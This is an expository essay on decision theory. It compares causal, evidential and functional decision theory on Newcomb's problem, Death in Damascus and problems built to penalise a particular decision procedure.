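# Decision Problems That Every Agent Loses and Problems That Punish One Procedure

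## Decision problems, predictors and three ways to lose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists test its rules on short invented cases. In some of the best-known cases, another party has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the payoffs around it. Some of these cases defeat every agent. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death predicts where a man will be tomorrow and waits for him there. Others defeat only agents that use a particular method of choosing, and an agent with a different method can win. Decision theorists often judge a method by how well its users do, so it matters whether a poor result is due to the method or the case.

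### Problems and procedures as programs

A decision problem is a rule that fixes which acts an agent can take and what the agent receives. It helps to write the rule as a computer program with an empty slot, into which any agent can go. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, treated Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes, in this way. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take box B alone, and nothing if the predictor expects the agent to take both. With a predictor that never errs, and with small changes to Slepnev's notation, the program is this:

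```
def world(agent):
    box_a = 1000
    if agent(rules) == "B only":      # the prediction
        box_b = 1000000
    else:
        box_b = 0
    if agent(rules) == "B only":      # the choice
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The word `agent` marks the slot, and the program calls whatever fills it twice. In the first call, the predictor runs the agent to find out what it will do. The second call is the agent's actual choice, and the program then returns a number, the agent's payoff. A predictor is any part of a problem that works out what some agent will do and sets the payoffs accordingly. It may simulate the agent, as here, or study it in some other way.

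The slot takes a decision procedure, a method that takes the description of a problem and returns an act. Here the description is `rules`, which stands for the text of the program itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) similarly describe the ideal procedure as one that receives a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision. They add that no machine could run this ideal procedure. It would serve to define exactly what "the best decision" means.

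The agent cannot learn its payoff by running the problem. The first step of `world` is to call the agent, which would run `world` again, and so on without end. The problem, however, can safely run the agent as long as the agent only reads the program's text and does not execute it, because each call then finishes. Even an agent that somehow escaped the loop would learn only the payoff of the act it was going to take anyway. Wei Dai made a related point in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that holds its own source code cannot settle what to do by running that code, because the question is what the code should have been in the first place.

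So the agent has to reason about the program. One way is to replace each call to the agent with a fixed answer and run the result. With "B only" in both places, the program above returns 1,000,000, and with "both" it returns 1,000. But a predictor may instead run a separate program that always gives the same answers as the agent, and then the substitution doesn't change the prediction. Slepnev's agent gets around this by searching for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I return this act, the payoff is that number". It then returns the act with the highest number it has found. If it can prove that the predictor's program gives the same answers as its own, the payoffs it derives will take that into account.

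Slepnev's agent is deterministic and returns only one act, so it will not take any of the other acts it considers. Of those statements, the one about the act it takes must be true if the proofs are sound, because the agent makes the "if" part true by acting. There is no comparable check on the statements about the other acts. Soares and Fallenstein describe the general difficulty as constructing a situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something that it doesn't do. The main decision theories offer competing ways to construct that situation.

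### Three theories and two boxes

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) all direct the agent to maximise expected utility: to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the act with the highest total. They part company over what it means to suppose that the agent takes a given act. Let V be the value of the outcome, a the act under consideration, and E the average that the agent expects in the light of its beliefs. Leaving out what the agent has observed, the definitions that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory* then come down to one line each:

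- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))
- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | a)
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(output of this procedure = a))

The EDT formula uses ordinary conditional probability, so the agent judges act a by how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken a. The "do" in the other two formulas comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, which sets one variable in a model of the world to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

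A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) states the rule as a preference for actions that causally promote good outcomes, even when those actions are a sign of bad outcomes they do not cause. An FDT agent intervenes on the answer that its procedure gives to the problem. Whatever depends on that answer changes with it, including any prediction made by running or modelling the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If we imagine one giving a different total for 6288 + 1048, we should imagine the other doing so too. In the program above, a CDT agent changes only the answer at the second call, while an FDT agent changes the answer at both calls.

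A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means imagining something contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this. Their formula works once someone supplies a correct map of what depends on the procedure's output, but they consider drawing such a map from observation to be perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

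FDT had two forerunners, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). In TDT, from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent chooses as if it determined the output of the computation it is running. In Dai's UDT, the agent also chooses its response to an observation without first updating its beliefs on that observation.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem of the two boxes, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought it to philosophers. In the usual version the predictor is very good but can err. Suppose that it is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. The expected payoffs are then:

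- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT and FDT agents both use these figures and take only box B, but for different reasons. The EDT agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that box B is full. The FDT agent considers what would happen if its procedure gave a different answer, and finds that the prediction would change too. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's first sum, which is evidently a mistake.)

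A CDT agent calculates the values differently. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one act does better than the other in every state that the agent cannot influence.

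A CDT agent can accept this argument without doubting the predictor. The agent can fully expect to find box B empty, and can agree that people who leave box A behind usually get rich. Stalnaker (1980) considered someone who has made the causally rational choice and would now bet against having won the million. If they had made the other choice, it would have been rational to bet on having won, but Stalnaker saw no cause for regret in this: "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

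EDT and FDT do not always agree as they do here. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer. On the simplest reading of EDT, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents who enjoy smoking go ahead, since neither the act nor the output of their decision procedure affects whether they have the lesion. Defenders of EDT have replies to this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think it too muddled to be worth keeping. It still shows the difference between a lesion, which is only correlated with the agent's choice, and a predictor, which works out what the agent will choose.

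### Three senses of losing

Each side in the debate over Newcomb's problem accuses the other of losing, but they mean different things by it. An agent can lose by ending up with little, by getting less than another act would have brought it, or by getting less than a different agent gets in the same problem.

The table below assumes a predictor that never errs, so luck plays no part. Carl, the CDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, takes both boxes. Gloria, from Yudkowsky's earlier work, looks up what each kind of chooser receives and copies the kind that receives the most, so she takes only box B. The last row is a different problem, in which both boxes are empty whatever anyone chooses or predicts.

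| Agent and problem | Payoff | Other act, boxes as they stand | Other act, prediction changing to match | Most that any agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gloria, Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Anyone, two empty boxes | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent facing two empty boxes gets nothing, but no other act would have helped and no other agent does better. Carl gets little, and far less than Gloria. Whether another act would have brought him more depends on which of the two middle columns one uses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone stopping Carl on the way out and asking what would have happened if he had taken one box. He answers that he would have left with nothing, and that he is glad he took both.

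Gloria's position is the reverse. In Yudkowsky's telling, a causal agent named Randy sees her reach for box B and calls out that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. By his reckoning she is making a mistake, yet she collects a thousand times what he would have got in her place. An agent can also get less than somebody else without getting a low payoff. Adding $1,000,000 to every payoff in Newcomb's problem would give Carl $1,001,000, which few people would call low, but he would still get $999,000 less than Gloria.

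The two middle columns differ for both Carl and Gloria, so a charge that either agent should have acted otherwise depends on which column the critic uses. That choice is what divides CDT from FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that every method of supposing an act yields its own principle of dominance. A critic who faults Gloria by the first of these columns has therefore already assumed that CDT's way of supposing is right, and one who faults Carl by the second has assumed that it is wrong.

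Comparing one agent with another avoids this difficulty, because we can run the program with each agent in the slot and compare the results without imagining an agent doing what it does not do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to judge decision theories by the utility that their followers achieve. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects that standard in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and holds that the rational choice is still to take both, since this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly all of those who irrationally take one end up with a million. A causal theorist can make the same objection to the table. Carl and Gloria fill the same slot, but the boxes have different contents by the time they choose. Carl takes the larger of the two sums available to him, $1,000 rather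 than nothing, while Gloria takes $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000.

Both camps accept a further reason for caution. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision rule that always picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that rewards exactly the agents who follow this rule. Those agents do better than everyone else, but nobody would take that as a reason to choose alphabetically. Causal theorists think Newcomb's problem is unfair in much the same way, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. An agent can therefore end up poor because no good outcome was available, or do worse than others because the problem rewards their procedure, so we need to ask when a loss counts as evidence about the decision procedure that led to it.

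## Problems that defeat whoever faces them

### Death in Damascus

No one can win anything by choosing between two empty boxes. A problem can also offer a large prize that no agent can win, if a predictor works out which act the agent will take and removes the prize from that act. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes the best-known example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight and hides, but Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew that they were to meet in Aleppo.

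According to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), versions of the story go back to the ninth century and probably earlier. Gibbard and Harper made it a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if it names the city where he will be. Nothing the man does now can alter the entry. But he regards his being in either city, Damascus or Aleppo, as strong evidence that the book names that city.

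Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a deterministic version, in which Death predicts perfectly from a detailed observation of the world at an earlier time. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. Fleeing costs $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with their loved ones than on a camel. If dying in Damascus counts as $0, the payoffs are:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
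|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Only two of these four cells can occur, because in this version Death never predicts wrongly. An agent that stays meets Death in Damascus and gets $0, and an agent that flees meets Death in Aleppo and gets −$1,000. The agent survives in the other two cells, but both require a wrong prediction.

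EDT and FDT agents compare $0 with −$1,000 and stay. The EDT agent treats fleeing as conclusive evidence that Death is in Aleppo. The FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs "flee" and finds that Death's book would then name Aleppo. A CDT agent uses all four cells, which causes problems.

### The general form

Death in Damascus belongs to a family of problems in which the prize goes to whatever act the agent does not take. In the notation of the earlier program for Newcomb's problem, the rule is:

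```
def world(agent):
    prediction = agent(rules)     # the entry in the book
    act = agent(rules)            # the choice
    if act == prediction:
        prize = 0
    else:
        prize = 1000000
    return prize - cost[act]
```

The problem can have two or more acts, each with its own cost. If the only acts are staying, at a cost of 0, and fleeing, at a cost of 1,000, the problem is the deterministic Death in Damascus.

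No deterministic agent can win the prize. Suppose such an agent is in the slot and returns the act a when it receives `rules`. Both calls run the same agent on the same input, so both return a. The act then equals the prediction, so the prize is 0 and the agent's payoff is minus the cost of a. This holds whatever a is and however the agent chose it, so the best payoff any deterministic agent can get is minus the lowest cost of any act.

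A predictor that studies the agent without running it gives the same result, provided that its prediction always matches the act. The proof thus extends to every agent that the predictor can predict, whatever the agent is made of. It relies on the following assumptions:

- The predictor tracks the agent that is actually choosing. In the program, both calls go to whatever fills the slot. If the first call went to a fixed program instead, an agent that acted differently from that program would collect the prize.
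- The predictor does not err. Suppose that Death went to the wrong city 1% of the time, whichever way the agent chose. Staying would then bring $10,000 on average and fleeing $9,000.
- No act escapes prediction. An agent that could base its choice on a truly random coin might escape. Indecision is no escape, however: Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent that is still revising its beliefs in Damascus when Death comes for it in the morning. To cover such an agent, the program would need a further line that counts a failure to answer as staying.

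A small error rate changes little if it is the same for both choices, because staying is still $1,000 better and nearly everyone still dies. For this reason, Soares and Levinstein (2017) treat perfect accuracy as a convenience in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which studies the same problem with every sum divided by a thousand. Error rates that differ between the choices can matter more. Armendt mentions a version in which the book is more reliable about one city than about the other. If Death erred 1% of the time about agents who stay and 2% of the time about agents who flee, fleeing would bring 0.02 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $19,000 on average, against $10,000 for staying, so EDT and FDT agents would flee.

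### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

An agent that flees ends up with −$1,000, which is $1,001,000 less than the best cell in the table. We can split this shortfall into an unavoidable loss, which is the gap between the best cell and the highest payoff any agent achieves, and an avoidable loss, which is the gap between that payoff and the agent's own.

| | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss | Payoff |
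|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that stays | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent that flees | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

A loss is "avoidable" here if some agent avoids it. Whether the agent that suffered the loss could have acted otherwise is a separate question, as disputed here as in Newcomb's problem.

In the general form, the unavoidable loss always equals the prize. It is the same for every agent, so it cannot show that one decision procedure is better than another. The avoidable loss comes entirely from differences in cost between the acts. If travel were free, as in Gibbard and Harper's original, and Death were infallible, every agent would get the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares added a $1,000 travel cost, so some agents do worse than others even though nobody wins.

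### Why a CDT agent cannot settle on a city

A CDT agent treats Death's location as something it cannot influence. Let q be its probability that Death will be in Damascus. It values the two acts as follows:

- Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000,000
- Fleeing: q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes was better for every value of the unknown probability. Here the better act depends on q, and q depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Gibbard and Harper wrote of the man, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Because Death predicts perfectly, an agent that is 90% sure it will stay must also be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. It then values staying at $100,000 and fleeing at $899,000, so it prefers to flee. Once it notices this preference, it expects to flee and therefore to find Death in Aleppo. If it becomes 90% sure of fleeing, it values staying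 at $900,000 and fleeing at only $99,000, so it prefers to stay.

Decision theorists call an act ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that is sure of taking it. For a CDT agent in Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for such an agent to end its deliberation. It can ride to Aleppo while believing it has chosen Damascus. It can keep revising its beliefs until Death arrives. It can stop after some number of revisions and do whatever looks best at that point. Or it can find a state of belief that needs no further revision and choose between the cities by some process it cannot predict.

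Armendt uses a theory of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms to describe how an agent might reach such a state. At each step the agent raises its probability of taking whichever act looks better than its present prospects, and adjusts its beliefs about Death to match. If it takes large steps, it may swing back and forth between the cities. If the steps shrink suitably, or if it revises continuously, it will settle at a point where the two acts look equally good. In the original problem, where neither city has an advantage, this point is a probability of one half for each.

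### Joyce's equilibrium

In 2012, Joyce made this resting point part of his account of rational choice. He argues that an agent should use all the relevant information it can get without giving anything up, and that its own current preference is such information. An agent that prefers to flee has learned something about where it will go, and therefore about where Death will be. It should take this into account before acting, and keep reconsidering its preference until it has nothing more to learn.

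To find the equilibrium, set the two values equal:

(1 − q) × 1,000,000 = q × 1,000,000 − 1,000

This gives 2,000,000q = 1,001,000, so q = 0.5005. Since Death goes wherever the agent goes, the agent must also be 50.05% sure that it will stay and 49.95% sure that it will flee. At these odds, Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, so a CDT agent credits fleeing with a slightly better chance of survival. The difference is one chance in a thousand, which is worth $1,000, exactly the cost of the journey. The agent values each act at $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, apparently because they left out the cost of travel.)

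The equilibrium fixes what the agent believes it will do, but not what it does. Joyce holds that an agent in this state may take either act, or toss a coin with any bias. To predict its behaviour, Soares and Levinstein also assume that the agent chooses by a mental coin whose odds match its beliefs, and which Death can predict but the agent cannot. On that assumption, the agent flees 49.95% of the time, and its average avoidable loss is 0.4995 × $1,000 = $499.50. It never survives, so its average payoff is −$499.50.

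Without the coin, the loss could be anything from $0 to $1,000. A CDT agent that happened to break every tie by staying would do as well as any other agent. Soares and Levinstein defend their assumption partly by pointing out that Joyce permits the coin. They also argue that a rational agent's beliefs about its own behaviour should match what it does over many such problems. This second argument has some force against the agent that always stays, because that agent can rely on its habit only while it doesn't know about it. If it noticed the habit, it would become sure of staying, the tie would disappear, and fleeing would look better by almost $1,000,000.

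The figure of about $500 is small because the cost of fleeing, c, is small compared with the value of survival, M. When c is less than M, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/2 + c/(2M) for staying and 1/2 − c/(2M) for fleeing. If fleeing cost $500,000, an agent that followed the coin would still flee a quarter of the time and waste $125,000 on average.

Soares and Levinstein also give a case that does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Cheating Death is worth $1,000 in this version. An agent who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods first, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there nets $500 and surviving there nets −$1.

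| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent does better in either city than on the mountain. A CDT agent therefore rules out Olympus by the dominance argument, goes to one of the cities, and dies with $0. EDT and FDT agents consider only the three cells on the diagonal, where Death has predicted correctly, and climb the mountain for $500. Again every agent dies, but the CDT agent could have avoided losing $500, whichever city it picks and however it picks it. Soares and Levinstein know of one possible exception among causal theories, Wolfgang Spohn's non-standard version, under which the agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

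Joyce's equilibrium also faces an objection from within causal decision theory. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, the philosopher Schwarz points out that the usual calculation values a state of indecision at the average of the acts it might lead to, which is $499,500 in the deterministic problem. But if Death can foresee how the indecision will end, an undecided agent is certain to die, and its real prospect is −$499.50. A CDT agent in this state thinks Death is about equally likely to be in either city, so deciding on Aleppo or deciding on Damascus looks far better to it than staying undecided. It therefore has reason to decide, but as soon as it does, it has reason to change its mind.

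Schwarz considers whether every choice in such a problem is irrational, whether decision theory gives no verdict, or whether it needs a fallback rule for problems without an equilibrium. He does not settle on an answer. In a comment on his post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that an agent cannot choose indecision. If an agent could, he argued, the theory would both require and forbid the same state of mind. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an option, but replied that a theory that recommends it must still take its disadvantages into account. His point matters especially in the deterministic version, where Death foresees everything, including the outcome of the mental coin.

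### The dispute about regret

Gibbard and Harper hold that whether the man stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he would have lived had he chosen the other city. Functional decision theorists reply that if he had chosen the other city, Death's book would have named that city instead. The table gives both answers for the deterministic version.

| What happened | Other act, with Death's city fixed | Other act, with the prediction changing to match |
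|---|---|---|
| Agent stayed: $0 | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Agent fled: −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Every agent has cause for very large regret by the measure in the middle column. By the last column, an agent that stayed has none, while an agent that fled can regret $1,000. Carl, the CDT agent who was glad to have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, used the middle column's method there. Here it would leave him wishing he had gone to the other city, whichever one he chose.

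As in Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist treats the prediction as fixed. The functional theorist treats only the prediction's accuracy as fixed, so on that view the entry in the book changes with the agent's destination.

In a deterministic world, each of these suppositions includes something that cannot happen. The past and the laws of nature together allow only one act, so the causal theorist has to change the past or the laws to imagine a different one. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the usual solution, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. We imagine that history is unchanged until shortly before the choice, that a tiny violation of the laws then makes the agent choose differently, and that the laws hold from then on. Death made his prediction long before the violation, so the prediction stays the same and turns out to be wrong. The functional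 theorist avoids the wrong prediction, but has to imagine that a mathematical function has a value it does not have.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the causal supposition conflicts with what the agent knows. A CDT agent fully expects to die wherever it goes, yet it chooses as if it had about an even chance of surviving. Soares and Levinstein add that the agent sometimes pays for a trip to a city where it is sure it will die.

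Armendt defends CDT by denying that the instability is a fault. He holds that an agent should at each moment prefer the act with the highest causal expected utility given its current beliefs. When its beliefs change, its preference may change too, but the earlier preference was still right for the earlier beliefs. The agent need not reach an equilibrium before it acts, especially if it could use the time for something else. If it can see that further thought would only lead to a tie, it can pick either city. Armendt accepts that the agent can foresee having grounds for regret, but it would have them in either city, so he does not count the prospect of regret against either act. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius does count foreseeable regret against an act, and requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium when it chooses.

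Armendt's defence is convincing for the original problem, where the cities are equally good and the man loses nothing by picking one. In the deterministic version, an agent that picks Aleppo also pays $1,000. Armendt can reply that the payment was reasonable given the agent's estimate of what fleeing would cause. But this reply assumes the causal way of supposing an act, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects the middle column of the table.

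Other philosophers regard the instability as a fault and have looked for a stable replacement. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible stable theory satisfies the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one act to another on learning that some proposition is true, and would also prefer it on learning that the proposition is false, then it should prefer that act without knowing which. A closer study of deliberation does not necessarily reconcile EDT and CDT either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, took a model of deliberation that had reconciled them on Newcomb's problem and applied it to unstable problems. The reconciliation failed in a version of Death in Damascus where one city is better than the other.

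A bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised isolates the question of what to hold fixed, because it involves neither a predictor nor any instability. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic. It can raise its arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together guarantee that the arm stays down. In Kment's version they are:

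| | Arm guaranteed to stay down | Arm not guaranteed to stay down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

As in Death in Damascus, only two cells of the payoff table can occur. An agent that raises its arm loses $1, and one that keeps it down wins $1. But a CDT agent holds the past and the laws fixed and finds that raising its arm is $9 better in either column, so it raises its arm and is certain to lose $1. Ahmed and Kment both consider this irrational.

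In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) defends CDT against a related dilemma about determinism posed by Adam Elga. She treats the laws of nature as predictors and relies on how a CDT agent's rating of its acts changes with its beliefs about what it will do. Kment instead proposes a compromise. An agent should hold fixed whatever its decision does not affect, as in CDT, but evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those fixed facts. An agent certain that such facts already determine what it will do should therefore calculate as an EDT agent does. In the deterministic Death in Damascus, such an agent would stay where it is and save the $1,000.

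## Problems that punish one named procedure

Every agent who faces Death in Damascus loses, whatever decision procedure they follow. A problem can also make only the followers of one procedure lose. Causal theorists who call Newcomb's problem unfair can appeal to this possibility. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, followers of some theory Q ask a causal theorist why they are richer than causal theorists, and the causal theorist replies that one could just as easily invent a predictor that punishes followers of Q.

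A problem can punish a named procedure T in two ways. A penalty on identity lowers the payoff of any agent that runs T, whatever the agent does. For a penalty on output, the problem contains a copy of T and lowers the payoff of any agent that acts as the copy does.

### Penalties on identity

In Yudkowsky's example, a predictor inspects an agent named Quenya at seven in the morning. If she is a Q-agent, it leaves box B empty, and otherwise it puts $1,000,000 there. Nothing Quenya chooses, or would choose, affects what is in the box. So no agent has a reason to leave box A and its $1,000 behind, and all take both boxes. Quenya, who is a Q-agent, gets $1,000, and an agent with any other procedure gets $1,001,000.

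In 2012 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as drnickbone, described the same arrangement in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, under the name Discrimination. There the predictor, Omega, empties box B if it detects that the agent is running TDT, one of the forerunners of FDT. As a program, with T for the procedure that Omega dislikes, Discrimination is:

```
def discrimination(agent):
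    box_a = 1000
    if runs_T(agent):                 # inspects the agent's code
        box_b = 0
    else:
        box_b = 1000000
    if agent(rules) == "B only":      # the choice
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The program for Newcomb's problem fills box B according to the agent's answer, but this one uses the agent's code, so two agents that take the same boxes can receive payoffs that differ by $1,000,000.

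A problem can also favour one procedure and penalise all the rest. Yudkowsky describes two versions of such a problem, which he calls the Alphabetical Box. In the harsher one, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her does not help, because the superintelligence monitors the agent's reasoning as well as its choice. In the milder version, box A is opaque. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically, and is empty otherwise. An agent that takes box A after calculating its expected utility therefore gets nothing, even though an alphabetical agent would take the same box.

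An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to escape such a penalty. In the harsher Alphabetical Box, Yudkowsky has the agent add an exception to its program, so that for one hour on a certain date it takes the alphabetically first of any two labelled boxes it faces, without considering the consequences. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose to make this change, and he does not think this reflects badly on maximising expected utility. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a problem that rules out this escape by paying $0 to any agent that implements, or has ever implemented, logical decision theory (LDT, a family of theories that includes FDT) and $100 to everyone else.

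Followers of a procedure can also do badly when nothing penalises them for following it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses. People with some rules would get cancer more often than people with others, but the lesion would cause both the rule and the cancer. Someone who switched rules would still have the lesion. The paper concludes that smoking remains the right choice.

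Formal comparisons of decision theories sometimes assume that agents are not penalized for the theory they use, apart from how it makes them act. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares how an agent in Newcomb's problem would fare if we set its decision theory to CDT, EDT or something else. It assumes that if two theories make every agent take the same act, the predictor is equally likely to predict two-boxing under either theory. Agents whose theory always makes them take one box therefore earn as much on average as EDT agents, and agents whose theory always makes them take both earn as much on average as CDT agents. A predictor that treated TDT agents worse than EDT agents, although both take one box, would violate the assumption.

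### Penalties on output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a penalty on output. Besides Carl, their paper has Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes any player who does what the copy does. Nobody inspects the player's code. Fiona would win if she acted differently from her copy, but she always loses because the copy runs the same procedure on the same input. Carl and Eve lose only if they happen to do what the copy does.

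We can turn Death in Damascus into a game of this kind by having Death go wherever a copy of Fiona would go, whoever the traveller is. Nothing changes for Fiona, so she stays in Damascus and gets $0. Carl can work out that the copy stays, so he flees, survives and gets $999,000. He no longer wavers between the cities, because his own plans are no longer evidence of where Death will be.

Problem 1 in *Problematic Problems for TDT* is less obviously hostile. Omega, which always tells the truth, informs the agent that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, Omega put $1,000,000 in box B, and if it took both boxes, Omega left box B empty. Box A holds $1,000 in either case. The payoffs are:

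| | Simulated TDT agent took only box B | Simulated TDT agent took both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the column now depends on what the simulated TDT agent chooses. A TDT agent can prove that its choice matches the simulated one, so it compares $1,000,000 in the top left with $1,000 in the bottom right and takes only box B. For any other agent, the simulated agent's choice has already fixed the column. A CDT agent takes both boxes by the dominance argument, without needing to know what the simulated agent chose. An EDT agent can reconstruct the TDT agent's reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes. The CDT and EDT agents each get $1,001,000, and the TDT agent gets $1,000,000.

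The TDT agent does much better here than Fiona does against her copy. It gets $1,000,000, and neither of its acts could have brought it more. Its avoidable loss, measured against other agents, is only $1,000. But box A can hold a larger amount, a. A TDT agent gets $1,000,000 by taking only box B and a by taking both, so it takes only box B as long as a is below $1,000,000. Its rivals then collect $1,000,000 + a. With $500,000 in box A, they get 1.5 times as much as the TDT agent, and with $999,999 they get almost twice as much. If a exceeds $1,000,000, the TDT agent and its simulated copy both take both boxes, so box B is empty for everyone and the gap disappears.

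Problem 1 works only against procedures that take one box, so it is also less general than the game with Fiona's copy, which works against any procedure. If Omega simulated a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent would take both boxes and box B would be empty. As the right-hand column of the table shows, an agent that acted like the simulated one, as a CDT agent would, would then get $1,000, the most any agent could get, and an agent that acted differently would get nothing.

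A TDT agent could take both boxes to stop its rivals from getting ahead. The simulated agent would do the same, so box B would be empty and nobody could get more than $1,000. In a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone considers whether TDT agents might do this so that their theory would spread at the expense of others. In a single game, they would give up $999,000 to erase a rival's $1,000 lead. Fiona can't stop her rivals this way, because whatever her copy does, an agent that does something else will win.

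The assumption that rules out penalties on identity allows Problem 1. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* requires only that theories that choose the same act get the same prediction, and a prediction from one fixed simulation is the same for every agent. The paper mentions this as an extreme case, in which the agent's theory doesn't affect the prediction. Theories that take both boxes then earn more than theories that take one, by exactly the contents of box A.

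*When to take one box, when to take two* describes a similar case, the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which a single prediction covers all participants. The paper holds that taking both boxes is right there, and presents the case in the hope that the intuition will carry over to the ordinary problem. Problem 1 suggests why a functional theorist would resist this step. The contents of its box depend on the answer the TDT agent's procedure gives, so that agent's situation is like Newcomb's problem. Every other agent's situation is like the impersonal problem, because the contents have nothing to do with its own procedure. Causal theorists don't think this difference should affect the choice.

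### How close the copy has to be

Both kinds of penalty depend on what counts as running T. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines an agent, TDT-prime, that differs from TDT only in some way that should be irrelevant. If TDT-prime can tell that Omega simulated TDT rather than itself, it can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

Another commenter gives a more exact version with two programs, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a comment containing the program's name. Omega simulates Alice and reveals the code it used. Alice finds that the code matches hers exactly, so she takes only box B. Bob finds a difference, concludes that he is not the simulated agent, and takes both boxes.

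In *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone turns this into a general strategy in which an agent takes both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise takes only box B. But each program still does worse than its rivals when Omega simulates that exact program. Omega may also say only that it picked the simulated program at random from all those that run TDT. No TDT agent can then rule out being the simulated one, so all of them take only box B.

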